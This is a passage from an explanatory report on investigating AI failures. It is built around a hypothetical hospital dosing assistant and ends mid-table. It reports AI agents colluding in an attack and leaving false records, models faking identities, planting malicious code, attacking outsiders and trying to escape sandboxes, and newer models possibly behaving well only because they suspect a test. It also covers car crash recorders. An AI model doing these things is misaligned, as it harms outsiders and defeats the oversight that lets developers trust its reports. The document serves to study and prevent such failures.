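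The agents did not seem to try to falsify their chains of thought. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its test had worked, right after the transcript displayed a false result. Mythos 5's stated beliefs had misled Anthropic, but in this case the agents' written reasoning helped expose false records of what they had done.

Entries can be missing from a record even when nobody has tampered with it. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

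Hospital investigators could similarly compare the assistant's log with the pharmacy's own records. If the log shows a dose of 0.5 milligrams but the pharmacy system received 5, something changed either the dose in transit or the log afterwards. The comparison works only if the assistant couldn't write to both records.

Investigators should also check who made each entry. Any agent could post on the board under any name, and one set off an unwanted action by accidentally using another's name. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but a signature showed only that a message came from the holder of a particular key, and there was no independent proof of who held it. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

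### Using a suspect model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model.

The investigators describe their analysts as "often-unreliable AI agents". The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could have made the attackers' reasoning look more innocent than it was. The investigators noticed no lies from GPT-5.6 Sol but weren't confident they would have caught them. It had already worked with other agents on activity it knew to be unwanted, and the investigators worried that reading about this could encourage it to collude again.

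These doubts affect some findings more than others. The count of messages on the board comes mostly from simple searches that other people could repeat. The agents' motives are less certain. The AI analysts reported that 97 of 100 agents had joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer, but the investigators didn't have time to check those classifications in detail.

They say this kind of inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI help. They spot-checked what they could but had to defer to the analysts on much of the rest.

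Tampering is another reason not to rely on a fresh copy of the dosing assistant, because the copy would read any trigger planted in the session and might misreport what it found. A hidden instruction could influence even another company's model. Investigators should give any AI analyst a read-only copy of the evidence, and read the passages behind its main findings themselves.

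## A flaw shared by every copy

A replay can show that a clean copy on a sound chip repeats the overdose, but it tests only one session. To show that the weights are at fault, investigators must also see clean copies fail, at a measurable rate, in new situations that resemble the incident. The hospitals can use that rate to judge how much danger remains in the copies they are still using.

### Widening the test

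Suppose investigators write 200 new patient records with doses such as "0,5 mg" and give each one to clean copies 100 times. They then repeat the test with the same records, using decimal points instead of commas. If 2% of the 20,000 answers to the comma records are tenfold overdoses, and none of the answers to the decimal-point records are, the model sometimes misreads decimal commas.

Investigators should also count how many records produced an overdose. If all 400 bad answers came from four records that failed every time, the cause is probably something narrower that those four have in common.

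They can then move further from the original case:

| New cases | What failures there would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same record, reworded | The failure doesn't depend on the exact wording |
| Other drugs and patients, with decimal commas | The model misreads decimal commas in doses generally |
| Lab results or invoices with decimal commas | The weakness goes beyond dosing |
| Other unfamiliar number formats | The comma is one example of a wider flaw |
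| The same records, given to other companies' models | Developers' training methods share a weakness, or the records would mislead almost any reader |

If the test cases are too similar to the cases used in the repair, a failed repair can look successful. The company might retrain the model on hundreds of records containing "0,5 mg", test it on more such records and find no errors, while the model still misreads "0,25 mg". The people who write the test should therefore keep some kinds of cases secret from the people who make the repair.

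Rewording a request can greatly change the chance that a model answers it harmfully, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick the model. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 such rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering one of the original requests harmfully, but a 19% chance with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

A family of cases can also be so wide that it hides a flaw. If only 1% of the test records contain a decimal comma, a 2% failure rate on those records becomes 0.02% overall, which the company might accept. Some cases may not belong in the test because a careful pharmacist might misread them too. For example, "1,000 units" means one thousand in the United States but can mean one in Germany.

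### The UK institute's 100 scenarios

AISI widened its own investigation after Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe the test:

1. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios, using guidance on which situations were likely to produce such an attack.
2. Each scenario gave the tested model a hacking challenge with a list of permitted targets. The internet seemed to be open by accident.
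3. The model started from a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed.
4. Another AI model simulated the result of every command, and could go back and correct a mistake that the tested model had noticed.
5. Graders recorded how far the model got in attacking an outsider, from researching a target to writing malicious code, creating a fake identity, influencing a reviewer and trying to deliver the code.

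Anthropic built its own reconstruction, a hacking challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. It also tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox (a closed test environment) during ordinary coding work.

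| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: severely harmful action | Anthropic: tried to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | 27% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested | Not tested |
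| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

These results are strong evidence of a flaw in Mythos 5's weights. Fresh copies repeatedly made the same kind of attack in situations that the original copy had never met. The sandbox results suggest that the flaw extends beyond hacking exercises, but it has limits. Mythos 5 did not attack in a simplified reconstruction of the attack on Hugging Face, and neither did any other production model that Anthropic tested. The company had also trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit badly designed scoring, and that version attacked in 38% of runs.

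The choice of test also affects which model looks worst. Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape the sandbox more often than Mythos 5, but did far less harm in the hacking challenge.

Opus 5 scored 1% in one test and 31% in the other. The gap is partly due to definitions, since Anthropic counted a fake identity as severe harm and AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to bring out bad behaviour, which the company says probably raised the rates. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Opus 5 would do harm in ordinary use.

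The two zeros in AISI's results may have different causes. Järviniemi and colleagues report that when GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, they mostly gave practical reasons, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it couldn't get an email address or pass a CAPTCHA. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often even if it were no more willing to do so. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because the model ran out of context space in 153 of 200 runs.

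Opus 5.5 attacked in none of its 300 runs, but its true attack rate could still be above zero. The runs covered 100 scenarios, three times each. If all the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the attack rate at about 1%. If the three runs of a scenario always turned out alike, there would be only 100 independent results, and the limit would be about 3%.

Souly and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in the ten scenarios where it had attacked most often in early testing. It tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 when they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. Tests run only with that sentence would have missed most of this behaviour, and the comparison also showed a simple way to prevent most of the attacks.

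In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. No human was there to answer, so the software sent an automatic reply telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs. The copies also share this automatic reply as part of their design, and developers can change it without retraining the model.

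### Did newer models improve or recognise the test?

Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggested in its September study that better training was responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise when they were being tested for misbehaviour.

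Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was an alignment test. The newer Claude models did both more often. If they held back only because they suspected a test, they could still attack in real use.

Suspecting a simulation may make a model more likely to cause harm. In Anthropic's reconstruction, every run with severe harm included a statement that the environment or the people in it were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra said its tool results were made up in 89% of runs. They were made up, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. But the model also cited false evidence. Souly and colleagues describe a run in which it called a file fingerprint fake, claiming that the fingerprint had 63 characters instead of 64, when it actually had 64.

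Replays of the real incidents offer some evidence for Anthropic's side, because the recorded pages came from the real internet and couldn't contain a simulator's mistakes. Anthropic had different models continue the session from the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. At a similar point in another incident, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did.

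This suggests that Mythos 5.1 really improved, while the evidence that Opus 5 did is weaker. But the replays lasted only one turn, the models were continuing another model's work, and they could still have guessed that they were in a test.

Comparing runs in which a model does and doesn't mention a test also can't establish whether suspecting a test changes its behavior. The scenarios that look most like tests may differ in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down. The hospitals could reduce this problem for the dosing assistant by mixing test records with ordinary ones and keeping the instructions and format the same.

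### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A company would rather find a shared flaw before it kills someone. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures from queries that haven't failed yet, by measuring how close each one came:

1. Take a sample of the queries the model will receive, and estimate each one's elicitation probability *p*. If the bad answer has a fixed wording, the model's token probabilities give *p* directly.
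2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Among *n* queries, the riskiest should be at about the top 1/*n*. Setting S(ψ) to 1/*n* gives ψₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*.
5. Convert the score back into a probability, *p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

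The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the upper tail approaches one of three standard shapes, and the method assumes the one called the Gumbel.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 patient records. The riskiest 1% have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a tenfold overdose, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. A line through just these two points has *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −19.5, and gives this forecast:

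| Number of sessions | Overdose probability for the riskiest record |
|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

The probabilities along this curve add up to about 1.3 expected overdoses in a million sessions, and the riskiest 1,000 records account for about 90% of them. If the company had taken one answer for each of its 1,000 test records, it would have had about a one-in-6,000 chance of seeing an overdose.

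The forecasts are rough. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about making dangerous substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 such queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

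When the researchers used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one bad answer, the typical error was a factor of about 20. With an error that large in the dosing forecast, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.06 to 25 overdoses per million sessions. The researchers also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and the company would be forecasting over four, from 1,000 records to 10 million.

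The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. If only 20 of 10 million records contain a decimal comma, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.2% chance of including one. The line would then be fitted to other dosing errors and could fail to reflect those caused by commas. Investigators can deliberately add records with commas after a death, but someone would have to think of testing commas to add them beforehand.

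Later researchers have made the probabilities easier to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed answer, though a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate is one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they could also forecast the worst risks in the other 70%. They tested only small open models answering single questions, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

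*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that needs only a model's answers. The researchers draw random prompts, keep the ones with the worst results, generate similar prompts and repeat. If four rounds each keep the worst 10%, the last group represents one prompt in 10,000. They used this method to estimate how often 12 models wrote extremely long answers, with as few as 200 trials. The search works only for failures that get worse by degrees. If a dose is either right or ten times too large, investigators can't tell which of the prompts that produced the right dose came closest to failure, unless they can see how probable the wrong dose was.

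Eshra and colleagues' results also changed with the method of generating prompts, so they warn against treating such probabilities as estimates of how often a failure will happen in real use. A probability such as one in 10,000 means little unless investigators also say which prompts they drew from.

### Following the flaw back into training

If the flaw is in the weights, the developer also needs to know how training produced it, or the next model may have it too. Anthropic tried to trace the source of what it calls biased reasoning, Mythos 5's habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue.

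It first ran 12 scenarios five times each on a series of models and had a grader score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. But several older models scored worse than Mythos 5, including Opus 4.6, which did severe harm in only 21% of runs in the hacking challenge. So biased reasoning alone can't explain why Mythos 5 did so much more harm. Greater skill at carrying out attacks or willingness to take risks may also have contributed.

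Next, the company searched records of the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. A classifier flagged mildly biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in this stage and 2.0% near the end. If training had generally rewarded such reasoning, the rate should have risen.

But Anthropic found a few bad tasks that an average could hide. In certain tasks on mock websites, flaws made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed passwords or invented payment details, and reasoned that this was acceptable because the site was fake. This behaviour appeared in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts and became rarer during training. Because the sites really were fake, the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

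The strongest lead was that Anthropic had left a type of training out of the version of Mythos 5 it released. It had trained two versions. The first practised on some impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second skipped this practice, and its training also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests.

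Anthropic later resumed training from a saved version of the model from midway through training, which had an average biased-reasoning score of about 5.2. Training with a wider range of alignment tasks lowered the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is better evidence than a comparison between separate models because both versions started from the same weights. Anthropic now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but it found no single root cause.

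This result also shows a limit of data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples that most affected an answer. The surest method is to retrain the model without the suspected examples, but doing this for each one would cost too much. Researchers instead estimate each example's effect on the answer from how it would have changed the weights. In the dosing case, that might lead them to a badly scanned textbook. But if the model misreads decimal commas because it saw too few of them, there is no bad example to find. Attribution also helps little when thousands of examples each contributed slightly.

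Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can help investigators decide what to test next. If a copy's activity after "0,5 mg" closely resembles its activity after "5 mg", they might predict that it will also misread "0,7 mg", then test that prediction. But even a clear account of how the model misreads a comma wouldn't explain why it learned to misread it.

### Is every failure systemic?

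Some people would call any fatal error by a deployed AI system a systemic failure, because a sound design should survive an odd input or a single fault. Hospitals can expect foreign number formats, and a company with 10,000 chips should expect a few bad ones. If either can kill a patient, every copy of the system was running without a check it needed, and investigators who stop once they find the bad chip will miss that.

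The cyber incidents fit that argument. A configuration error connected the models to the internet, and Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened without that error. But the company expects individual safeguards to fail sometimes, and says Claude should "behave appropriately when other layers fail". In this view, Mythos 5's conduct isn't excused by the open connection that let it reach real systems.

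If we take this argument to its limit, however, "systemic" means only that something went wrong. After any accident, somebody can name a check that would have prevented it. No system can survive every combination of faults, and extra checks have drawbacks. If a dose alarm goes off too often, nurses may start ignoring it. Calling every death systemic doesn't help the company decide whether to replace a chip, correct a network setting or withdraw the model.

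The word is more useful if the hospitals decide in advance which faults the system must survive. They should include a single wrong number from a chip, since such errors are known to happen and a maximum-dose check is easy to add. They might leave out an attack by someone who controls the assistant, the pharmacy system and all their logs. If a bad chip then causes an overdose, investigators can conclude that the wider system was flawed even though the weights were sound.

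Investigators should also say what they think the copies share, and test it. If they suspect the weights, clean copies should fail on new records often enough to matter. If they suspect a missing dose check, they can feed the system a wrong dose on purpose and see whether anything stops it from reaching the nurse.

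## What crash recorders capture and what they miss

Investigators can replay or edit a failed session only if it was saved. In cars, event data recorders save data about a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule that lengthens the recordings, reports that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year in the United States have one.

### A buffer, a trigger and a lock

The recorder is usually part of the unit that controls the airbags. While the car is running, it writes speed, braking and other readings into temporary memory. Each new reading replaces the oldest, so the memory holds only the last few seconds of driving.

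In a crash, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory, along with readings from the crash itself. Under the US rule, the trigger is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A crash may cut off the car's battery, so a capacitor stores enough power to finish copying the data.

If an airbag fired, the recorder must lock the record so that nothing can overwrite it. The manufacturer can choose whether a recorder with full memory overwrites an earlier crash in which no airbag fired, or doesn't save the new one, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US regulations.

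### The 15 required fields

The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, doesn't require cars to have a recorder. If a light vehicle has one, though, it must save these 15 fields:

| Period | Required fields |
|---|---|
| The seconds before the crash | Speed, accelerator or throttle position, brake on or off |
| One second before | Driver's seat belt, airbag warning lamp, number of times the car had been started |
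| During the crash | Forward change in speed, its maximum, and when the maximum occurred |
| Airbags | When the driver's and front passenger's airbags fired |
| About the record | Number of crashes in the sequence, time between the first two, number of starts when somebody downloaded the data, whether the file is complete |

Steering, engine speed, anti-lock braking and stability control are optional, so a recorder can meet the standard without showing whether the driver swerved.

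Under the original standard, recorders take speed, accelerator and brake readings twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. They may miss a brake tap shorter than half a second because it can fall between two readings. A reading labelled one second before the crash can also come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before impact and impact. This is a reason to be cautious about the Toyota crashes in which the brake seemed to come on in the last second.

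### Why 20 seconds, and when

In 2015, Congress told NHTSA to determine how much recording time investigators need. The agency's study found that a five-second recording missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of crashes where the car left the road. Approaching and crossing an intersection typically took 13 to 15 seconds, so a five-second recording could easily leave out a driver running a red light.

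The 2024 rule therefore requires 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second. This raises the number of readings per field from 11 to 201. Across the three required and four optional fields, the extra readings add only about 1.3 kilobytes per crash. NHTSA put the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, while a carmakers' group estimated $5.40 plus development costs.

General Motors told NHTSA that eight seconds of recording was more than enough. Other critics wanted new kinds of data before longer recordings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, supported the longer record but said that understanding crashes with driver assistance would require more data fields. NHTSA replied that new fields were outside the scope of the rule.

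Carmakers were originally supposed to comply by September 2027. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced that date with a gradual schedule:

| Vehicles made from | Share of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2028 | 25% |
| 1 September 2029 | 50% |
| 1 September 2030 | 75% |
| 1 September 2031 | 100% |

Small manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033.

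Carmakers had warned that they might switch recorders off if they couldn't redesign them in time. NHTSA said in 2024 that it didn't share that concern, but in 2026 it gave the same risk as a reason for the delay. The threat is credible because recorders are voluntary, and it matters because a car with a five-second recorder is much more useful to investigators than a car with none.

### Crashes that leave no record

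The trigger measures what happens to the car, which can be very different from what happens to the person it hits. Suppose a car weighing 2,000 kilograms hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 63 km/h and carries the pedestrian along. By conservation of momentum, the car slows by

63 × 80 ÷ (2,000 + 80) ≈ 2.4 km/h.

That is less than a third of the threshold, so a collision that kills someone may leave nothing in the recorder. Glancing crashes can also fall below it, because the rule checks each direction separately. A car that loses 7 km/h forwards and 7 km/h sideways has changed velocity by 9.9 km/h overall, but neither figure reaches 8 km/h.

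A recorder can also lose power before it finishes saving. Ford told NHTSA that one of its 2007 models could store more than 20 seconds of data, but the module storing it had no backup power. Longer recordings take longer to save, so some cars will need larger capacitors for backup power. The last of the 15 fields shows investigators whether a file is complete.

Even a complete file does not record what the car's software was doing. The rule, in the version on CustomsMobile, defines the accelerator reading as the "driver-requested" acceleration measured by the sensor on the pedal. Paired sensor faults like those NASA studied could therefore appear in the file as the driver's request. If Task X had stopped in a car with a working recorder, the file might have shown the car speeding up with the pedal released. Investigators would then have known that something was wrong with the throttle, but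 not which program had stopped.

### The United Nations rules

The UN's Regulation 160 makes crash recorders compulsory, and Europe has applied it to all new cars and vans since July 2024. It requires 23 fields of pre-crash data, and a later version added data on modern safety systems. But the minimum recording is still five seconds at two readings a second. The American rule covers fewer kinds of data but will require a longer recording.

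Neither was designed for self-driving cars. Regulators have developed a separate device for those, the data storage system for automated driving. It saves time-stamped flags for events such as control passing between the human and the machine. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, says that logging the driving system's braking, signalling and emergency responses lets investigators check whether it followed the correct procedure.

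In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving that require such storage (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, identifies the text as UN Regulation 185. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States backed the rules and that an official told AFP they should take effect in January 2027. NHTSA would still have to write its own rule before American cars needed the device.

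To explain why a car braked late, investigators need a record of what its software had detected, not only a flag showing that it braked. The UN working group on recorders approved definitions for detected objects in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). The group also agreed on wording for power and communication failures, but not on whether the storage should resist fire.

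### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with a safety operator behind the wheel. It weighed about two tonnes and was going about 39 mph (63 km/h), so the impact might have slowed it too little for an ordinary crash recorder to save anything.

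Uber's own logs were far more detailed. They recorded how the software classified each object and where it expected the object to go, which allowed the NTSB to reconstruct what happened:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | None, or along the next lane |
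| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but because its path prediction kept restarting, it never detected her steady movement across the road.

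With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, so that it wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The log lets us estimate what that second cost. The car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop, its speed at that point would have been

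√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph instead of 39. This ignores the short time that brakes take to respond.

The log revealed a shared flaw, since any Uber car running that software would have discarded an object's history in the same way. Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data through a revised version of the software, which identified a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before the impact and began braking soon afterwards.

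But the log didn't show why the original software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB learned from Uber that the design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The driving data also didn't show where the operator was looking. A camera inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and other records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. An investigator who mainly wanted to know whether Uber's other cars were safe could reasonably have named the software as the main cause. The log supports both accounts, and the choice between them depends on the inquiry's purpose.

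### San Francisco: the footage after the first stop

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

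Cruise had both video and software logs. A law firm hired by Cruise asked Exponent, the engineering firm that had earlier worked for Toyota's lawyers, to analyse them. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and that it was designed to pull over after a side impact. One camera had a view of the woman's legs, but the software wasn't tracking them. Video alone would have shown the car moving off again without explaining why.

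This was also a shared flaw, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. The record was less useful for separating the injuries caused by the Nissan, the first impact with the Cruise car and the dragging. Doctors would have to judge how much harm each one caused.

The bigger dispute was over what Cruise told regulators. Its staff met with several agencies the next day, when many people at the company already knew about the dragging. They planned to play the video without explaining it, and they didn't mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the footage up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the full video. The law firm found that a bad internet connection might have kept some officials from seeing all of it.

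Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging too. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. The law firm blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, and said the evidence didn't establish that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. But in 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

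No log in the car could have shown what officials saw on a video call or what the staff intended. Regulators wouldn't have needed to ask about either if they had received the complete file directly.

### Key Largo: the file on Tesla's server

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

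Within minutes, the car had packaged video and other data from the crash, sent the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy. During the lawsuit that followed, Tesla said it couldn't find the file. An expert for the plaintiffs examined the car's Autopilot computer and recovered traces showing that the upload had succeeded. Tesla then found the file on its servers. The company said it had made a mistake and denied hiding anything.

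The data helped both sides. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and he hadn't braked in time. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs used the recovered file to argue that the car had detected the obstacle but hadn't warned him, and that Tesla shouldn't have allowed Autopilot on that kind of road. If they were right, other Teslas with the same software had the same flaw.

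The record could show what McGee did and what the software detected, but not whether a warning would have made him look up in time or whether Tesla's marketing had led him to trust Autopilot too much. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. That split was a judgement based on all the testimony and couldn't have been read from a log. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

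### Designing a better recorder

A recorder has to be running before anything goes wrong, and its buffer has to go back to before the first mistake. In Tempe, a buffer covering only the last second would have shown that the car reacted too late, but not the reason, which was in the preceding five seconds of data.

The trigger should respond to harm, even when the car barely slows down. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed revision of Regulation 160 would add triggers for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and for automatic emergency braking. But a trigger that is too sensitive records many irrelevant events. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (OICA and CLEPA, 2026), from two groups representing carmakers and parts suppliers, describes sudden deceleration as an unreliable sign of a crash in trucks. One answer is to keep recordings of minor events for a short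 time and lock those of any event that may have injured somebody until an investigator releases them. Tesla's car instead deleted its own copy of the recording after uploading it.

The record should also include the software's version, what it detected, how it classified each object, what it predicted and which action it chose. CLEPA warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing too much data could needlessly raise costs. That is a fair objection to keeping every camera image from every trip, but a much weaker one to keeping a short summary of what the software did. If a car saved 20 bytes about each of 50 objects, ten times a second for 20 seconds, the file would be about 200 kilobytes.

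The manufacturer shouldn't have the only copy. Part 563 partly addresses this for ordinary crash data by requiring manufacturers to make a download tool commercially available, and US law gives ownership of the data to the car's owner or lessee. These rules didn't cover the file in the Benavides case, so the plaintiffs depended on Tesla until their expert found the traces.

An engineering group told NHTSA that somebody could use a car's diagnostic port to steal or delete crash data, and proposed locking the port with encrypted keys. NHTSA declined to add this to the 2026 rule because it was beyond the rule's scope. A car could also send a hash of each locked record to an independent body at the time of the crash. The body would then know that the file existed and could later check whether anyone had changed it, without learning where the driver had been. The hash couldn't restore a deleted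 file, so somebody besides the manufacturer would still need to keep the file itself.

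## What deployed models would need to record

Car recorders measure what happens to the car, so they can miss a crash that kills a pedestrian. A company that runs a language model can avoid a similar gap by working out which tests investigators will want to run after a failure, and saving what they will need to run them.

### The fields each test needs

In the dosing case, each candidate cause calls for different evidence:

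| Candidate cause | Fields the test needs | What investigators can't decide without them |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | Full context, tool calls and results | Whether the copy read "0,5 mg" or a version of the record that somebody corrected later |
| Session state | Snapshot of saved memory, summaries and open files, and the text each summary replaced | Whether the previous patient's weight was still in the summary |
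| Hardware fault | Identity and error history of every chip involved, token probabilities | Which chip to test, and whether it calculated something wrong |
| Serving fault | Software build, settings, routing, batch sizes | Which other servers had the same fault |
| Tampering | Access and change logs, hashes of the weights and prompt that the server loaded | Whether somebody altered the system, and from which account |
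| Shared flaw with a trigger | Version hash, full context | Whether the copies still in use have the weights that failed |
| Shared flaw that shows by chance | Settings, random seed, token probabilities | Whether "5" was an unlucky draw or the work of a broken sampler |

The company should save the context as the exact tokens the model read. The same text can split into tokens in more than one way, and a log of the visible conversation may leave out the system prompt or a summary.

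Token probabilities may seem unnecessary, since investigators can recompute them by giving clean weights the recorded context. But the recomputed numbers show only what the server should have calculated. If the company also saved what the server did calculate, before the sampler removed any tokens, investigators can compare the two:

| Server's probability of "5" | Clean probability of "5" | Where to look |
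|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | The weights and the context, since any copy would probably have made the mistake |
| 96% | 0.0001% | Something before the sampler, such as a chip, a compiler or altered weights |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | The sampler, or chance, which the random seed can often tell apart |

Without the server's own numbers, the last two rows look the same.

Large models usually run on several chips at once, so the record has to list all of them. It should also include their error counters, which take up almost no space. A history of failed comparisons with other chips would be more useful, because the counters can miss silent errors.

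These fields may be spread across several organizations. The hospital has the patient's record and the pharmacy order, while the firm that built the assistant has the prompt and saved memory. The model's developer has the weights, and a cloud provider may be the only one that knows which chips ran the session. They all need to attach the same session number to their records, or investigators won't be able to match the records.

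### The proposal by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan

In 2025, Ezell and colleagues proposed a list of what developers should record about AI agents. They sort the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors include training data, prompts and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent found. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term doesn't imply that a model thinks like a person.

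One overdose can involve all three. The training data might have contained too few decimal commas (a system factor), the record came from abroad (a contextual factor), and the copy misread the dose (an error of understanding).

The proposal separates what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask:

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
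|---|---|---|
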